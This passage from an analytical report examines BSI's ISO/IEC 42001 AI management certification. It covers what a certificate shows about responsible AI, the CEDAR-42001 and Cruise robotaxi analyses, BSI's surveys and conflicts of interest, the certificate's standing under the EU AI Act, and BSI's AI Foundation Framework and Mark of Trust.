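The order in which BSI certified these companies after KPMG is also uncertain, because the announcements come late. Darktrace, for example, waited about two months to announce its certificate. In April 2026 BSI (2026) used the headline "Australian firm Sekuro is first to achieve BSI AI certification", although it had said nearly the same of another Australian firm a year and a half earlier. The text below the headline makes a smaller claim, that Sekuro was the first *cybersecurity business in Australia* to be certified.

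The announcements don't include audit reports, so outsiders can't tell how many nonconformities BSI found, how serious they were or how the clients fixed them. BSI said in a press release that its assessment of Sekuro "highlighted strong leadership involvement", but didn't mention any weaknesses. Companies that failed their audit or gave up after stage 1 have little reason to tell anyone, so these cases include only successful audits.

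### How many clients BSI has

On its product page, BSI invites customers to join "more than 100 organizations" that are "now working with BSI to gain" certification. Some of these may be months from stage 1, and some may never finish. It is unclear whether the figure includes companies that already have certificates, such as Darktrace. BSI could have issued well under 100 certificates or, if the figure counts only companies still in progress, more than 100.

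The page does not give the number of certificates issued. BSI comes closest to giving one in its April 2026 announcement about Sekuro, where it says that "only a small number of organizations" have been certified against the standard, apparently by any certification body. BSI alone is therefore unlikely to have issued far more than 100 certificates by that spring. Both statements come from BSI, which benefits from looking popular on a sales page and from making a new client look exclusive in a press release, so neither can replace an independent count.

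## Does a BSI certificate show that AI is governed responsibly?

BSI claims more for its certificate in some documents than in others. Its strongest claims are in a sales brochure, *AI management system certification* (2025), which says that certification "demonstrates ethical AI practices" and signals that an organisation "adheres to the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation in November 2025, it wrote that certified organisations demonstrate that they develop and manage their AI systems "responsibly, transparently, and ethically". BSI is more careful on its 2026 product page, where it offers "credible evidence" to show clients and partners, and "independently assessed AI governance credentials" for tenders.

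The careful version of the claim is easy to defend. Without a certificate, a customer usually has only the vendor's word that it manages its AI well. BSI's auditors come from outside, ask for records, talk to the people who do the work and return every year, so a company with a polished AI policy that nobody follows should fail. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) has a clause on suspending certificates, withdrawing them or reducing their scope. That possibility gives companies some reason to comply if customers have come to rely on the certificate, as Darktrace says two of its large customers did.

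The claims about ethics are harder to defend. They concern how an organisation's AI treats people, and an auditor can conclude that a management system meets the standard without finding that out.

### What the certificate does not permit

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer, could therefore write on its website that BSI had certified its AI management system, but it could not print "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the repair estimates its AI produces.

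To put a mark of conformity on an AI product, a company needs a separate product certification scheme. Such a scheme can take the management system certificate into account to avoid repeating checks. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance for damage connected with their audits, but a note explains that this is not product liability.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) go further in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, arguing that a certificate attests to a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. They add that the standard for certification bodies states this. The labelling rule is narrower than they claim, but their conclusion follows from what the auditors examine.

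### Safe, fair and lawful

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure the gap between conforming to the standard and managing a dangerous machine well. They invented Meridian Robotics, a company that runs a fleet of mobile robots, and wrote its policies, risk records and procedures. They then broke clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions and answered each from these documents. Meridian conformed on 143 (89.9%).

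Next they scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities. They averaged the scores for how well Meridian monitored the practice, improved it and connected it to the other parts of the robot system. An average of 2.5 or more counted as "high assurance". Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34.3%) reached it.

Meridian's records show how such a gap can arise. The company had an independent emergency stop and had validated its robots' stopping distances. But nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and the company had excluded the fleet's communication network from the scope of the management system, even though the network carried the stop messages.

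The 34.3% is not an estimate for real companies, because the researchers wrote the evidence, scored it and chose the threshold. Under four other scoring rules, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, so BSI could not have certified it until it corrected them. Some of those corrections might have closed the gaps. The example supports the narrower point that a practice can satisfy a clause and still be too weak for the machine it governs.

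Surve and colleagues also applied their method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. From the public record, the researchers could answer only 51 of their 159 questions about Cruise, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. Accident reports concentrate on what went wrong, so a lopsided result is unsurprising. ISO/IEC 42001 was published more than two months after the accident, so the case does not show a certificate failing.

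The case better shows which problems an auditor can find and which need a technical test. One major nonconformity concerned communication and disclosure, and another how the car behaved after a collision. Before the accident, an auditor could have asked who at Cruise was responsible for telling regulators about crashes, and checked what the company had disclosed about earlier ones. The auditor could also have asked for evidence that Cruise tested the car's behaviour after collisions. But finding out that the car could lose track of a person beneath it and drive on required running that scenario or one close to it. Surve and colleagues leave such work to technical specialists and use the audit evidence to decide where the specialists should look.

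Fairness raises the same difficulty. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion recognition software from an interactive art installation. They assessed it with questions about the AI system itself, taken from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. At first, the datasets contained too little information about race and age to show whether the software worked equally well for everyone. They switched to datasets with that information, and technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance.

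They assessed their own system on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so this is a demonstration rather than independent evidence. Still, a company could have documented the original datasets properly and met its own data quality requirements, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, without learning whether its software was fair.

Auditors must know the legal obligations that apply to AI, so they may well notice that a client has overlooked one, but they don't rule on whether the client complies with the law. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an invented chest X-ray system that orders follow-up tests at some clinics without a human's approval. A certificate could help the developer show due care in a negligence suit, but it wouldn't establish whether the system should have ordered the test.

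### Do certified organisations do better?

BSI's brochure lists benefits such as greater efficiency, faster adoption of technology and a lower risk of legal trouble, but gives no figures for them. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications that use large language models, describes the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Evidence of the standard's effects will take longer, since even an accredited certificate from late 2024 is not due for renewal until late 2027.

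To test whether certification makes a difference, researchers could count complaints and serious AI incidents at companies for two years before and after they are certified, and do the same for similar companies that didn't seek a certificate. Comparing certified companies with all others wouldn't be enough, because companies that are already well managed find certification easier and might do better even without it.

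Even then, the counts could be misleading. A company that sets up a proper channel for reporting concerns will probably record more of them at first, which would make certification look harmful.

Studies of older standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, could provide only indirect evidence. A factory can count its defective parts, but if an AI system unfairly turns down a loan applicant, it's possible that nobody notices, including the applicant.

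### What BSI's surveys measure

BSI often cites surveys instead. When it launched the standard, it mentioned a poll in which 61% wanted global guidelines for AI. In July 2025 BSI reported that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. This came from a survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, which the research firm Focal Data ran between 13 and 24 February that year. BSI did not say in its release how many were senior leaders. In November 2025 BSI added that 26% of business leaders said their organisation was "taking steps to align to ISO/IEC 42001".

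All of this is evidence of demand, but none of it shows that certification works. The respondents behind the 63% figure were thinking of AI tools that an outsider had validated, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor assesses the management system around the tools. The figure is a better argument for BSI's testing services than for this certificate.

The 26% of leaders who said they were "taking steps" to align with a governance standard could have meant anything from buying the standard to booking an audit. BSI's February 2025 survey found that 22% of business leaders had an established AI governance programme, and in July 2026 BSI put the share with a programme at 24%. Both figures are below 26%, so many of the leaders taking steps have probably not got very far, though the surveys may have asked different people.

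### Who pays, and who advises

The client pays for the audit, so BSI has a reason to keep clients happy. Every certification body has this conflict of interest, as do the firms that audit company accounts. BSI also publishes the standard, teaches courses on it and offers a pre-certification assessment. Publishing is probably the least of these problems, because BSI's rivals can audit against the same text and BSI earns money from selling the standard whoever does the audit.

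It is less clear whether ISO/IEC 42006 allows the assessment, which BSI's brochure calls "a voluntary and advisory step" that highlights gaps, weaknesses and areas for improvement. The standard bars a certification body from giving its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It exempts work before the audit only if the sole purpose is to determine the audit's scope and whether the client is ready for it. The body cannot recommend specific solutions. It also cannot carry out the client's internal audit, even if it calls the audit an "inspection" or "assessment".

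Elsewhere in the brochure, BSI says the purpose is to determine "scope, readiness, and capability", which is close to the wording of the exception, so "advisory" may just be careless marketing. Whether the exception applies depends on what BSI's assessor tells the client. The assessor can point out that Tarn has no impact assessment, which is a finding about readiness, but telling Tarn to use a particular template and rate each harm from one to five would be advice.

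BSI would stay within the rule if it:

- limited its reports to findings about scope and readiness;
- kept the assessment clearly short of a full audit;
- gave the client no reduction in the later audit time.

It should also drop the word "advisory".

Staff of a certification body can teach training courses that are open to the public and contain only generic information, but this exception does not cover in-house courses for a particular client. BSI's brochure advertises public courses, which is consistent with this rule.

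BSI's consulting division needs more care, because the ban also covers consultancy on subjects other than AI. For example, if BSI acted as Tarn's external data protection officer, it could not also certify Tarn's AI management system. RvA treats mixing certification with consultancy as a serious failing and has accredited BSI, which is some evidence that BSI's practice is better than its brochure suggests.

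### What the certificate is worth under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities start by assuming that a company that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so a certificate against it gives no presumption of conformity.

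The newer number, BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, could mislead people, because "EN" means that the text is a European standard but not that it is a harmonised one. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists "None" under "Directives or regulations" in its catalogue entry for the same text. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act.

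Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and the European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for it, EN 18286. In *EN 18286*, the slides from a BSI webinar, BSI staff Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) say that ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance about an organisation, while EN 18286 gives assurance that each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life. They see a large overlap in leadership, planning and support, but find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with authorities. They conclude that a standard for organisations "cannot carry Article 17 alone".

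On 21 July, BSI staff correctly noted that the Official Journal did not yet cite EN 18286. Two days later, BSI's press release for the British edition, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity". The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so BSI's claim was almost twelve weeks early. It is now true for Article 17. For risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, the slides list other standards, which were still drafts in July.

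The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has about a year or more to add what the Act requires for each system.

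BSI also wants to become a notified body under the Act, which would let it assess certain high-risk systems. It was still under evaluation in November 2025, and it is unclear whether BSI has since been designated. Its Dutch company already had a price list, BSI's *Artificial Intelligence NB Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities (EUR)* (2025), with a standard rate of €4,356 a day for assessing technical documentation, datasets and models.

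BSI (2026) argued in its recommendations on the omnibus that notified bodies should be able to assess the training, validation and testing datasets of AI in regulated products. BSI would earn money from this work, but the argument is reasonable. It also implies that good management records are not enough for these products.

The EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses it lists, including hiring. Companies that only deploy a system have other duties. Customers should therefore be wary of the claim in the webinar slides that "any provider or deployer" of high-risk AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment.

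### The AI Foundation Framework and the Mark of Trust

BSI now sells organisations another way to show that they take care with AI. BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) describes seven modules that customers can buy separately. Five assess how a customer manages AI, and two test AI systems.

| Module | What BSI checks |
|---|---|
| AI Governance | 8 controls |
| AI Management | 33 controls, with ISO/IEC 42001 as one of two reference standards |
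| AI Cybersecurity Management | More than 90 controls |
| AI Privacy Management | 38 controls |
| AI Data Management | 81 controls |
| AI Resilience Testing | How systems stand up to red teaming (deliberate attempts to make them fail), penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| AI Performance Testing | Performance, bias and robustness, using criteria from eight reference standards |

In the management modules, customers take a short course, score themselves and then have BSI verify the result. They receive a report, a maturity rating and a BSI Mark of Trust. The 33 controls in the AI Management module are BSI's own selection, not the 38 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, and passing the module does not certify an organisation to the standard.

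The testing modules address the weakness the Cruise case illustrates by producing evidence about how a system behaves. It is unclear how much of the performance testing BSI does itself, since, according to the guide, customers should submit their own performance metrics for verification.

BSI designed the scheme, chose the controls and awards the mark, and customers set the maturity level they want to reach. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, means that the organisation met every applicable requirement of a public standard, which rival bodies audit under the same rules. The guide mentions BSI's UKAS accreditation as assurance of its abilities and impartiality. That accreditation is for certifying management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and the guide does not claim that it extends to the framework.

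BSI also claims in the guide, "We wrote the standards that became the international standards for managing AI", and says the same of information security and privacy. This is fair for information security, where the international standard grew out of a British one, but for AI it is an overstatement, one that BSI avoided in January 2024.

The framework also raises the consultancy problem again. BSI promises to "guide you through each module, step by step", and the AI Management module is meant to show customers what to improve. If a customer later applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, BSI would have to show that this guidance had not been company-specific advice. For its pre-certification assessment, BSI can rely on the exception for checks of scope and readiness, but that exception fits less well with a module that rates maturity and recommends improvements.

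Customers can earn the mark through any of the seven modules. One company might have it for eight governance controls and another for withstanding a simulated attack, so a buyer should ask for the report behind the mark.
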